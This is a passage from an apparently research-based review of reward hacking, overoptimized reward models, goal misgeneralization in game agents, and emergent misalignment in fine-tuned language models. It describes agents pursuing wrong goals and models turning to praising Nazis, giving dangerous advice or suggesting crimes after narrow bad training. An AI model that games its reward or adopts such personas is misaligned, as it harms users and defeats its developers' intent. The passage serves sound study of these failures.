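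If the proxy is x + 0.4y, which is about 22° off, the policy reaches the same side at (2.5, 1), then turns south-east and ends at (3, 0), the best possible point. In this triangle, a proxy less than about 27° off loses nothing once training finishes, and one slightly further off loses everything. A small error may therefore do no harm, but the size at which an error becomes disastrous depends on the shape of the set of possible outcomes as well as on the two goals.

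Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and randomly generated environments, using pairs of random rewards at various angles to each other. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Since the rewards were random, this figure is weak evidence of how often goals learned by real systems would behave this way.

They also give a rule for when to stop. If the angle is at most θ, training should stop when the proxy gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times its highest possible rate. This gives the best worst-case result of any stopping point along the path, provided the rate of gain only falls during training. In the triangle, the rule stops the policy at the longest side for both proxies. This saves a true reward of 2 for the proxy that is 45° off, but gives up 0.5 of the 3 available for the other.

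In the experiments, the rule always prevented a fall, but the average loss of reward ranged from 10% to 44% across environments. The rule also needs a reliable limit on the angle, because stopping early may not help if the proxy is further off than its designers believe.

### Low error in training, high regret afterwards

Developers often judge a reward model by its average error on data like its training data. Karwowski and colleagues warn that a reward model can be accurate on such data and still lead to bad behaviour, because optimizing a policy against it changes the behaviour it scores.

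A reward model with a small average error can still lead to a policy with large regret, which is the difference between the most reward the policy could have earned and what it did earn. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, the best possible behaviour earns 0.9, and the reward model's average error is 0.001. The model could be exactly right about 99.9% of the data and give a perfect score to worthless behaviour in the remaining 0.1%. A policy that fully maximizes this score always chooses the worthless behaviour, so its regret is 0.9. If the starting model already behaves this way one time in 1,000, a policy that does so every time has a KL divergence of only 6.9 nats from the starting model.

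Better accuracy on the same data helps less than one might expect, because an average error of one in a million can still mean being completely wrong about a behaviour that makes up a millionth of the data. Testing alone can rule this out only if the average error is smaller than the probability of the rarest behaviour the policy could adopt. That might be practical in a small maze, but a language model has more than $10^{2000}$ possible token sequences (strings of words and word fragments), according to Kwa and colleagues.

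This is a worst case, like the spiked goals of Cross and colleagues, and most reward models should do better. But developers can't tell how much better from accuracy on ordinary data, so they need evidence from the behaviour that optimization produces.

### Proxies that correlate with the goal

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from how people choose proxies in practice. In one example, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic among human drivers. The true reward is a short total commute for everyone, and the proxy is average speed. The proxy seems reasonable because, when people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes.

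"Correlated Proxies" calls a proxy r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the situations and actions that arise under some base policy, such as ordinary driving. It defines reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and getting a lower true reward than the base policy does. This happened in the paper's experiments with proxies for traffic control, managing a simulated pandemic, regulating blood glucose and training a language model. The theorems about independent errors would not lead us to expect optimization to do worse than the base policy.

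Their remedy is a penalty for moving away from the base policy, measured by the χ² (chi-squared) divergence,

$$\chi^2(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x\frac{(P(x)-Q(x))^2}{Q(x)}.$$

The χ² divergence penalizes large increases in rare behaviour much more severely than the KL divergence does. The policy that raised the frequency of some answers from one in $10^{18}$ to one in 100,000 has a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats but a χ² divergence of about 100 million.

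They prove that this penalty gives a minimum improvement in true reward. To see why, put both rewards on a scale where their standard deviation under the base policy is 1. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus an uncorrelated error, and a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) limits how much the average error can change. If the proxy improves by g, the true reward improves by at least

$$\frac{g-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}.$$

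With χ² = 1 and g = 0.9, the formula guarantees an improvement of 0.52 when the correlation is 0.9, but only 0.07 when it is 0.5. When χ² is very large, it guarantees nothing. As with quantilizers, the protection depends on staying close enough to a safe baseline.

Laidlaw and colleagues use a penalty that compares the situations a policy reaches as well as its actions, because a single unusual turn can put a car on a different road for the rest of the journey. In their experiments, this led to higher true reward in every environment than training with a penalty that compared only actions.

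### Overoptimized reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the gold model's judgements of pairs of answers. They then optimized answers against a proxy and scored them with the gold model.

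The gold score first rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they found that

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d),$$

where α and β depend on the proxy and on the method of optimization. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

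The best-of-n score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.4, the peak is at d = 1.25, or about 1.6 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of 12 answers. The gold score there is 0.625. It returns to its starting level at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers, and goes below it after that. The formula for reinforcement learning peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. With the same α and β, this is about 4.5, or 20 nats, and the gold score there is about 1.8. (The real coefficients differ between the methods, so this doesn't show that reinforcement learning is safer.)

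Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the score fell more slowly. More data also helped, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The size of the model being optimized made little difference. The score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who fears that capable systems will exploit any flaw, but it rests on only two sizes. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the formulas may fail for models that can.

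They attribute the fall mainly to the extremal effect, since optimized answers grow less like the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. Collecting fresh judgements should therefore reduce the problem. Under some simplifying assumptions, retraining the proxy k times during optimization adds βd ln k to the final gold score. At the peak in the example, retraining four times would raise the score from 1.8 to about 4.3.

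The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, and uses GPT-4's judgments to measure true quality. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted them about equally well, so the rise and fall in quality is better established than its exact shape.

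Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-n experiment at a larger scale, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion and as many as 300,000 comparisons. They wanted to know how much optimization a given amount of data can support. In their theoretical model, the true values of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the average gain can't exceed

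$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit that the data impose on improvement from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations, so 500 times as much data allows only about 37% more improvement. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can't raise this limit and risks overoptimizing the proxy.

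In the experiments, the best gold score at each amount of data grew almost exactly in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, and the pattern persisted when random noise changed about a third of the labels. But with the smallest proxy, a curve based on ln M fitted nearly as well. Aouad and colleagues haven't tested the law with human judgements or by training a policy.

Imperfect proxies produced real improvements, but every proxy had a limit, and better proxies raised that limit slowly. These findings fit neither extreme view of value fragility.

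### Measuring the tails

Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores from real reward models have light or heavy tails. They examined two open models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and another, Starling, with 7 billion. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores were ambiguous for random sequences, but roughly normal for 16,000 sequences written by a language model.

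Sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so the researchers also searched for sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. But the language model was so unlikely to write it that producing it 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. Both tests suggest light tails, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

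Light-tailed errors shouldn't make the gold score fall if they are independent of an answer's true quality. So if the tails are light, the fall that Gao and colleagues saw needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely one is that the errors aren't independent. Answers that a proxy greatly overrates may have features that people dislike.

Kwa and colleagues give an example of how much independence matters. The true value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 when the true value lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The errors have light tails and average zero at every true value. But almost all the highest scores come from options with true values between −1 and 1, so the average true value of the top-scoring options stops growing as the scores rise. (Kwa and colleagues say that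 this average tends to 0, but a direct calculation gives 1.) With independent errors of the same size, the average would grow without limit.

Researchers would need a trusted measure of true value and a much more powerful search to settle whether the tails are light or heavy. They could then measure how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. If errors above 10 occur once in 22,000 cases and errors above 20 once in 485 million, the probability falls exponentially and the tail looks light. If the figures are one in 1,000 and one in 8,000, it falls as a power law and the tail looks heavy. Researchers would also have to check how good the most overrated options really are. If these are about average, hard optimization gains nothing, but if they are much worse than average, it can do serious harm even when the tails are light.

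This would still measure a reward model, and the goal a system learns from the reward may have different errors. To measure those errors, researchers would have to offer the trained system increasingly extreme options and compare its choices with people's judgements of the results.

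## How far goals strayed in trained game-playing agents

Small computer games are the easiest place to distinguish the goal a system has learned from the reward that trained it, because researchers know the reward exactly and can move one object and watch where the agent goes. In the best-documented cases, some agents whose goals had little in common with the intended one did only mild harm, while one agent whose goal differed slightly from it destroyed everything its reward depended on.

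### A coin at the end of every level

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels that all had the coin against the wall at the right-hand end, then tested it on levels with the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and reached the end, but generally ignored the coin on the way.

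The agent may have given the coin a little weight. A character that can't see the coin will sometimes hit it by accident, so the researchers worked out how often such a character would miss it, and their agent missed it less often. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and network, their agent earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or invisible, so it apparently gave the coin no weight.

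Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable to test whether the agent was trying to move right or to reach the wall. In all 114 runs where it reached the wall, the agent went straight through, which fits "move right" better.

The system's critic, which estimates how good each situation is, gave its highest estimates when the character was touching the wall but hadn't yet passed through it. Across 950 images, the coin made no discernible difference to these estimates. If the system had chosen its moves by comparing them, it would presumably have stopped at the wall. The system had therefore learned two wrong goals, and its behaviour depended on which part chose the actions.

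Running to the right and collecting coins have almost nothing in common conceptually, so the agent's goal was grossly wrong. But the only harm was the missed coins, because the game doesn't penalize reaching the end without one.

### Corners, colours and keys

In Langosco and colleagues' version of the cheese maze, the mouse also went to the usual corner when they put the cheese elsewhere. The agent made the same kind of error as in CoinRun, pursuing a place instead of an object, with the same kind of consequence.

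In another set of mazes, the agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so it couldn't rely on the line's position. It was then given a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs, not counting runs where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

It isn't clear that this agent did anything wrong. "Yellow things" and "diagonal lines" are both close to "yellow diagonal lines", and nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape mattered. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization only because they assume the agent was meant to collect lines. By that standard it usually failed completely, but the same behaviour would have satisfied a designer who cared about colour.

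In a fourth game, the agent collects keys and uses each one to open a chest. Only opening chests earns a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it even tried to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen, and wasted the rest of the episode with a chest still closed.

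Collecting keys is closely related to opening chests, since the agent needs keys to open them. It also happens more often, which may be why the agent learned to pursue it. An agent that hoards keys but eventually opens every chest loses only time, while one that spends the episode chasing the keys on display also leaves chests unopened. Average reward was much lower on the test levels than in training, but the drop is not a clean measure of the reward lost by pursuing keys, because the agent may have been able to open a different number of chests in the test levels.

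### Partly wrong goals

Learned goals can also be wrong to different degrees. Shah and colleagues describe a spectrum of goals that all fit the training, from the intended goal to the "maximally misgeneralized" goal.

In the game Monster Gridworld, an agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The best plan is to collect shields while there are monsters, and apples once the monsters are gone.

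The researchers trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which there were almost always monsters left. In these episodes, always preferring shields worked well, as did preferring them only when monsters were present. The researchers then let the agent play for 200 steps, long enough for it to destroy all the monsters in many games. Once the monsters were gone, it collected fewer shields and more apples than an agent that always preferred shields would have, but more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200 steps. Its goal was somewhere between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters were present.

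The agent's goal was only slightly wrong, and the loss was modest. It had learned what shields were for but gave them too much weight once they were useless. The reward contained enough information to correct this, because in training the agent earned points for the apples it ate and never for picking up a shield. But within 25 steps, the agent rarely had a reason to treat shields differently.

The other example of a spectrum had much worse results. In Tree Gridworld, an agent earns a point for each tree it chops down, and new trees grow faster when more are left. If n of a maximum of 10 trees are standing, the chance that a new one appears is

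$$r=\max\!\left(10^{-6},\ 0.3\,\frac{\ln(1+n)}{\ln 11}\right).$$

This is about 22% with five trees, 9% with one, and one in a million with none. The agent should therefore chop slowly when trees are scarce. It learns continuously, without separate training and test periods, and nobody resets the world if something goes wrong.

At first the agent was so clumsy that getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Its experience during this period was consistent with both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". As its skill improved, it cleared all the trees in most of the 256 copies of the world running at once, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the last few trees standing, usually between six and nine by the end. In other runs, where the chance of regrowth from bare ground was exactly zero, the forest never recovered.

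Chopping trees quickly and chopping them sustainably are similar goals, but by pursuing the first instead of the second, this agent lost nearly all its reward, in some runs permanently. The agent's own growing skill caused the distribution shift, much as a more capable AI system might reach situations its training didn't cover. One could object that the agent was ignorant rather than misdirected, because it had never experienced the trees running out. It also took a long time to learn to chop sustainably, so it is doubtful that a little tuning would have been enough to teach it, as Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires.

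### A misleading partner

The clearest case of a learned goal doing worse than random behaviour is Shah and colleagues' agent, which followed a partner around coloured spheres. In training, the expert partner sometimes disappeared partway through an episode, so the agent learned to follow it, remember the order of the spheres and carry on alone. Training also included a separate exercise in predicting the partner's position, but following the partner never earned a reward in itself.

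The agent's learned goal of following its partner was related to the intended goal of visiting the spheres in the right order, since following someone who knows the order is a good way to find it. Collecting keys is similarly a good step towards opening chests. The agent usually visited the spheres correctly on its first try when it followed an expert, but the same goal became harmful with the misleading partner.

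This case is also better evidence than most that goal misgeneralization can happen by accident, because another team had built the agent to study how AI systems learn from others, not to demonstrate a failure. But Shah and colleagues later added the misleading partner as an artificial test.

### One mouse, two goals

An agent described as having a single wrong goal may have a mixture of goals. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined another of the mice that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top right 5-by-5 area of a 25-by-25 grid. They tested the mouse with the cheese outside that area, keeping only the 5,239 mazes where the route to the cheese split off from the route to the top right corner, so the mouse had to choose between them.

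The mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time and otherwise usually went towards the corner. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a later student project on the same network, notes that the mouse also gets stuck elsewhere, but very rarely. The mouse had therefore learned to pursue the cheese, though not reliably.

The mouse was also more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was near the top right corner or near the point where the routes split. A statistical model used the cheese's distance from each, with the second measured both in steps through the maze and in a straight line. It correctly predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese 82.4% of the time. Always guessing that the mouse would reach it was right 71.4% of the time, so the model removed more than a third of the errors.

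Mini and colleagues conclude that the mouse has several goals that depend on context, and that seeing cheese nearby activates one of them. A simpler explanation is that it has one goal, which values both the cheese and the corner, and values each less the farther away it is. The apparent effect of straight-line distance counts against this, because walls make that distance irrelevant to how soon the mouse can eat. But leaving straight-line distance out lowered the model's accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%, and the researchers are cautious about whether it affects the mouse's choices.

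They also looked inside the network. About halfway through, it has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. Eleven channels tracked the cheese. The researchers replaced the numbers in these channels with numbers recorded in another maze. When the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, the mouse's most likely move at the deciding point changed in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

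Changing one number out of 32,768 was often enough to send the mouse to a chosen spot, although this worked less well for spots far from the usual route to the corner. A channel like this could record where the cheese is without making the mouse pursue it. Moving the cheese also steered the mouse better than editing all eleven channels did, so other parts of the network must help it find cheese. But the edits show that information about the cheese influences where this mouse goes, which would be surprising if its only goal were to reach the corner.

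This mouse's goal therefore looks less wrong than if it cared only about the corner, because the goal includes cheese but gives it too little weight when it is far away. If the theorems about omitted and underweighted attributes are a guide, underweighting the cheese should usually be much safer than leaving it out. Similar mice trained with the cheese in only the top right square, or the top right 2-by-2 area, did not pursue cheese outside the 5-by-5 area at all, so a modest difference in training was enough to change underweighting into omission.

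### Goals left over from earlier training

Most of these agents trained on a single task. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* examines the effect of training on a second task, using 108 maze agents. Twelve learned to reach only one kind of object, such as a red cross, while the other 96 learned to reach one kind and then a second. The researchers offered each agent every pair from 24 objects, some in colours or shapes it had never trained on, and ran 100 mazes for each of the 276 pairs.

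Nothing in training determined how the agents should choose between these objects, so they could have chosen erratically. Instead, their choices were fairly consistent. The researchers gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the agent would choose object A over object B with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

Scores based on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs.

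Agents often kept goals from the first task after training on the second. To explain this, the researchers modelled the value of an object as the sum of the values of its features. Training on an object raises the values of its features until their sum reaches a target. In a simplified version, suppose the target is 4, every value starts at 0 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on red crosses gives "red" and "cross" a value of 2 each. When training switches to black crosses, they are already worth 2 because of their shape, so training adds 1 each to "cross" and "black", bringing them to 3 and 1, while "red" stays at 2.

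This agent now values black crosses at 4 and red crosses at 5. It would choose the red cross about 73% of the time, even though it was most recently trained only on black ones. "Black" has half the value it would have had if the agent had trained on black crosses from the start, because the agent already valued crosses, so training had less value to add. The real agents showed all three effects: old values persisted, shared features gained value, and existing values limited new ones.

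In the full model, some features can be easier to learn than others. The model has 57 adjustable numbers, which the researchers fitted to a larger set of 298 agents. When they fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it also predicted the preferences of agents trained in two stages. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so the order accounts for only a small part of the differences between agents.

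These results are evidence against the idea that training produces goals too chaotic to predict, at least in simple mazes. But the researchers trained each agent only once, so they didn't directly test whether repeating the training would give the same goal. The features were also limited to colour and shape, which makes it easier for such a simple model to work.

These agents mostly generalized by shape, which the researchers attribute to the inductive biases of convolutional networks, a common type of network for processing images. But Langosco and colleagues' agent also used a convolutional network, and it chose the yellow gem by colour. The particular objects or other details of training must matter too, so knowing the type of network isn't enough to predict what an agent will pursue.

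### Adding exceptions to training

More varied training often corrected the learned goal. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find it anywhere. In Monster Gridworld, an agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

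Langosco and colleagues made the training mazes more varied by gradually enlarging the area where the cheese could appear. The mouse became more likely to reach cheese elsewhere, but it continued to rely on location until the area was quite large. This surprised them, because "go to the corner" no longer fitted the reward perfectly. It is therefore hard to know in advance how many exceptions are enough to correct the goal.

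Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest letting an adversary choose the training mazes. The adversary looks for mazes with high regret, where the mouse gets much less reward than it could. If the mouse always heads for the corner, regret is zero when the cheese is there, so the adversary puts the cheese elsewhere until the mouse learns to go to the cheese.

They prove that this works in an idealized setting. A mouse that did the best possible thing in every maze would have zero regret everywhere, so the lowest possible worst regret is zero. If training stops only at a mouse whose worst regret is within ε of that minimum, the mouse loses at most ε in any maze, and therefore at most ε on average on any other mix of the same mazes. Training against the adversary therefore couldn't stop at the corner-seeking mouse, as ordinary training can when the mazes that reveal its goal are rare, because the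 adversary would find one of those mazes.

In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than training on randomly chosen mazes, and the more advanced ones failed less often. Regret-based methods still sometimes produced the wrong goal, because in practice adversaries don't always find the most revealing mazes.

The method also requires that training include situations that reveal the agent's goal, and that the reward be correct in them. Both requirements are easy to meet for cheese in a maze, but they would have been much harder to meet for the scheduler that learned to book restaurants, because someone would have had to think of including a pandemic in its training.

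### Distance and cost

Nearly all these learned goals scored well in training, which is why training kept them. Some were similar in concept to the intended goal and others were remote from it, but this distance was a poor guide to how much damage they did. "Move right" is much further from "collect the coin" than "chop quickly" is from "chop sustainably", yet the tree-chopping agent did far more damage.

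How much the agent could lose mattered more. A CoinRun agent that pursues the wrong goal can do no worse than earn nothing. The tree-chopping agent could destroy the source of all its future reward, and the partner-following agent could collect one penalty after another. This fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result that the harm from omitting an attribute depends on how far that attribute can fall, which wasn't far in CoinRun and the mazes.

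The agents also had few ways to push their goals to an extreme. At the right-hand end of a CoinRun level, even a perfect optimizer could move no further right, except when the researchers made the wall passable. None of the experiments gave an agent such a wide range of options that a slightly wrong goal might favour something bizarre, so they don't test value fragility. They are better evidence of which goals training produces.

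Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to show the failure, and they warn that these examples are weak evidence of how common it is. They suggest changing features that stay fixed in training, such as the position of the coin, and measuring how often a change exposes a wrong goal.

The descriptions of the learned goals are the researchers' interpretations. Langosco and colleagues call theirs hypotheses and accept that other goals might explain the same behaviour. The results with the passable wall supported "move right" over "move to the wall", but they couldn't rule out every alternative.

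The goals found in these games are easy to describe, which is some evidence against the claim that training produces incomprehensible drives. But the researchers built most of the games around a simple proxy and then looked for it. The three distances also failed to predict about 18% of the mouse's choices, and the object scores failed on about 10% of pairs. Noise probably explains some of these failures, but others could come from drives that nobody has thought to test for.

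## Whether language models' goals shift wholesale or by small degrees

The game-playing agents learned their goals from scratch, usually from a single task. A language model already has human concepts from pretraining before developers try to give it a goal, and it can imitate many kinds of people. Flawed training can therefore change it in two ways. It can change the model's persona, the coherent character it has learned to enact, so that many traits change together. An assistant that turns into a villain this way has a grossly wrong goal. Training can also leave the character the same but shift the weight of one value slightly, which is a form of drift. An assistant that comes to care a little too much about pleasing its user has a slightly wrong goal.

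### Two small early errors

Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten worked examples. Each example showed how to evaluate an expression with two unknowns, such as x + y − 3, by asking the user for their values. Gopher then asked the right number of questions for expressions with one or three unknowns. But when given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer.

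The examples fitted both "ask for what you need" and "ask at least one question". Gopher followed the second rule, even though the prompt included an instruction to give the answer once it had all the values. This happened without retraining, and the only harm was an unnecessary question.

The other early case is InstructGPT's advice on how to steal from a grocery store, which may have come from a wrong reward or a wrongly learned goal. One of InstructGPT's creators told Shah and colleagues that the rewards for such answers were probably noisy, because some raters preferred the harmful answer and others didn't. Either way, the model seems to have given too much weight to being informative rather than become malicious.

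### From insecure code to praise for dictators

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a much larger change. They fine-tuned finished language models, or trained them a little further, on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes without disclosing them. The models then began to praise Nazis, give dangerous medical advice and lie about facts in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

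How often models give misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley's team found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 preregistered questions. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming. Even these models usually gave acceptable answers.

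Betley's team also trained models on secure code, which didn't cause the effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the secure and insecure examples share fewer than 5% of their requests, which weakens the comparison. A more informative control used nearly the same insecure code, but the user requested it for teaching a class on security, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. This suggests that the models learned something from what the code implied about its writer.

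Emergent misalignment isn't goal misgeneralization in the strict sense, because the training examples were themselves bad. It matters here because models trained to have one fault acquired many.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that the effect wasn't specific to code. They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. They counted a response as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted something illegal or unethical, so merely wanting more power didn't count.

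Training on wrong answers caused misalignment in every area, while training on correct answers caused none. A model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked how to make money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, which is worrying because people checking the data are more likely to miss subtle errors.

Wang and colleagues got similar results by using reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers. Because a reward contains far less information than a written example, they inferred that general misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. References to taking on a "bad boy persona" sometimes appeared in the model's written reasoning.

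### Finding the persona inside the network

To see what had changed, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal activity into features that ideally each correspond to one concept. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 that had increased most in the misaligned models, tested the effect of strengthening or weakening each one, and kept the ten that affected misalignment most.

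The most powerful feature, named the toxic persona feature, was active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o answer like a comic villain, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several other features were related to sarcasm.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) repeated this kind of analysis on four open models. Strengthening a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. In a search of a million web documents, the text that activated the important features included recurring stories about villains and domination.

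A related method from Anthropic, called persona vectors, starts with a trait that someone has described in words. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the vector is the difference between a model's average internal activity when it shows the trait and when it doesn't. If h is the model's internal activity at some point and v is the vector for "evil", researchers can change the activity to

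$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

Adding a vector for evil to a model's activations makes the model act more evil, and subtracting it makes the model act less evil. Researchers can also measure how far training moves a model along this vector, and a team at Anthropic found that narrow fine-tuning caused broad shifts in persona.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, has since proposed a general theory based on such findings. It suggests that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, someone using a chatbot is talking to something like a character in a story. The theory implies that developers can sensibly reason about models in human terms and should put good examples of AI characters in the training data.

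If this is right, the grossly wrong goals that are easiest to cause in a language model are humanlike. An assistant that became a fictional villain would be terrible, but nothing like Yudkowsky and Soares's chatbot that wants meaningless word fragments. People can recognize a villain and reasonably guess what else it will do.

### Why a narrow lesson spreads

Anna Soligo and colleagues have argued that a model learns a general change in behavior more easily than it learns to write insecure code and change nothing else, even though the narrow change seems simpler. Wang and colleagues offer an explanation. If pretraining has already given a model a persona that would write bad code, strengthening that persona is a quick way to fit the examples, and it also strengthens the persona's other habits.

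As a toy example, suppose a language model's tendency to write insecure code is the sum of two parts, one from a general "bad character" feature and one from a feature specific to code. Gradient descent changes the weight on each feature in proportion to the feature's strength, so each part grows in proportion to the square of that strength. If the general feature is three times as strong, it accounts for nine tenths of the change. Training that raises the tendency to write insecure code by 5 points then also raises the tendency to give bad medical advice by 4.5.

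Nadaf distinguishes two accounts of how training on a narrow task might change a model's behaviour broadly. On the inference account, the model treats bad examples as evidence about their author and revises its idea of who is speaking, which affects every topic. On the accumulation account, the changes that help with the narrow task also affect other behaviour as a side effect.

To test these accounts, Nadaf looked for the persona in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any bad training. The model read the same responses twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as careful. The difference in its internal activity between the two readings was similar in four unrelated areas. When Nadaf removed this shared part of the activity throughout training on bad advice, the rate of misaligned answers was 0% instead of 27.7%.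 Removing a random part of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the shared part to the original model caused misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

This is good evidence that the persona came before the training, at least in this model. It is weaker evidence that the persona can be separated from the narrow lesson, because removing the persona also stopped the model from learning to give bad advice. Removing the persona only after training eliminated about a third of the misalignment.

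Nadaf also had trouble reproducing Betley's second control, in which the same insecure code was provided for teaching. The first training step pushed the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers when the code had no stated teaching purpose. But after 375 steps, models trained on that code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8% for models trained on the teaching version. Intent may therefore matter less in smaller models than Betley's result suggested.

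### Not one villain

Researchers have reported emergent misalignment from many kinds of training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* lists 49 training sets from this research, 41 of which had reportedly caused the effect. They cover 19 areas, including sport and taste in art.

*Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in research that describes models in human terms, tested two kinds of odd but harmless preference. Models trained on unusual aesthetic tastes gave misaligned answers 5.9% of the time, and models trained on scatological preferences did so 4.5% of the time. Earlier researchers had found a rate of 4% after training on malicious code. A liking for out-of-tune recorder solos hardly seems to be evidence of an evil author. It might be evidence of a contrary or eccentric one, or any unusual training might slightly weaken a model's good behaviour.

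Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed criticism of the persona account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how similar 822 ordinary questions were to the bad training data. After training, the models gave more evil answers to questions closer to the data. The average rank correlation between distance and evil was −0.73, where −1 would mean a perfect inverse relationship. The misalignment is therefore broad but uneven, and developers could partly predict, before training a model, where it would appear.

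Different kinds of bad training also seem to produce different changes. Li and colleagues found the direction in which each kind of training moved a model's internal activity. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, with an average cosine of 0.77, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The directions for bad medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, with an average cosine of −0.04.

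In one model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own misalignment direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in the version trained on insecure code raised them to 15.3%. If every misaligned model shared a single evil persona, removing either direction would have reduced misaligned answers.

Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with ordinary ones that they told to be evil. Averaged over four models, distance from the training data hardly mattered when the evil came from an instruction, and they conclude that emergent misalignment isn't a general change of persona. But the models differed widely. The contrast between instruction and training is clear in some models and absent in at least one, the open model Olmo, where the correlation was −0.66 with the instruction and −0.65 with the training. In Gemma, the correlation with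 the instruction was +0.69.

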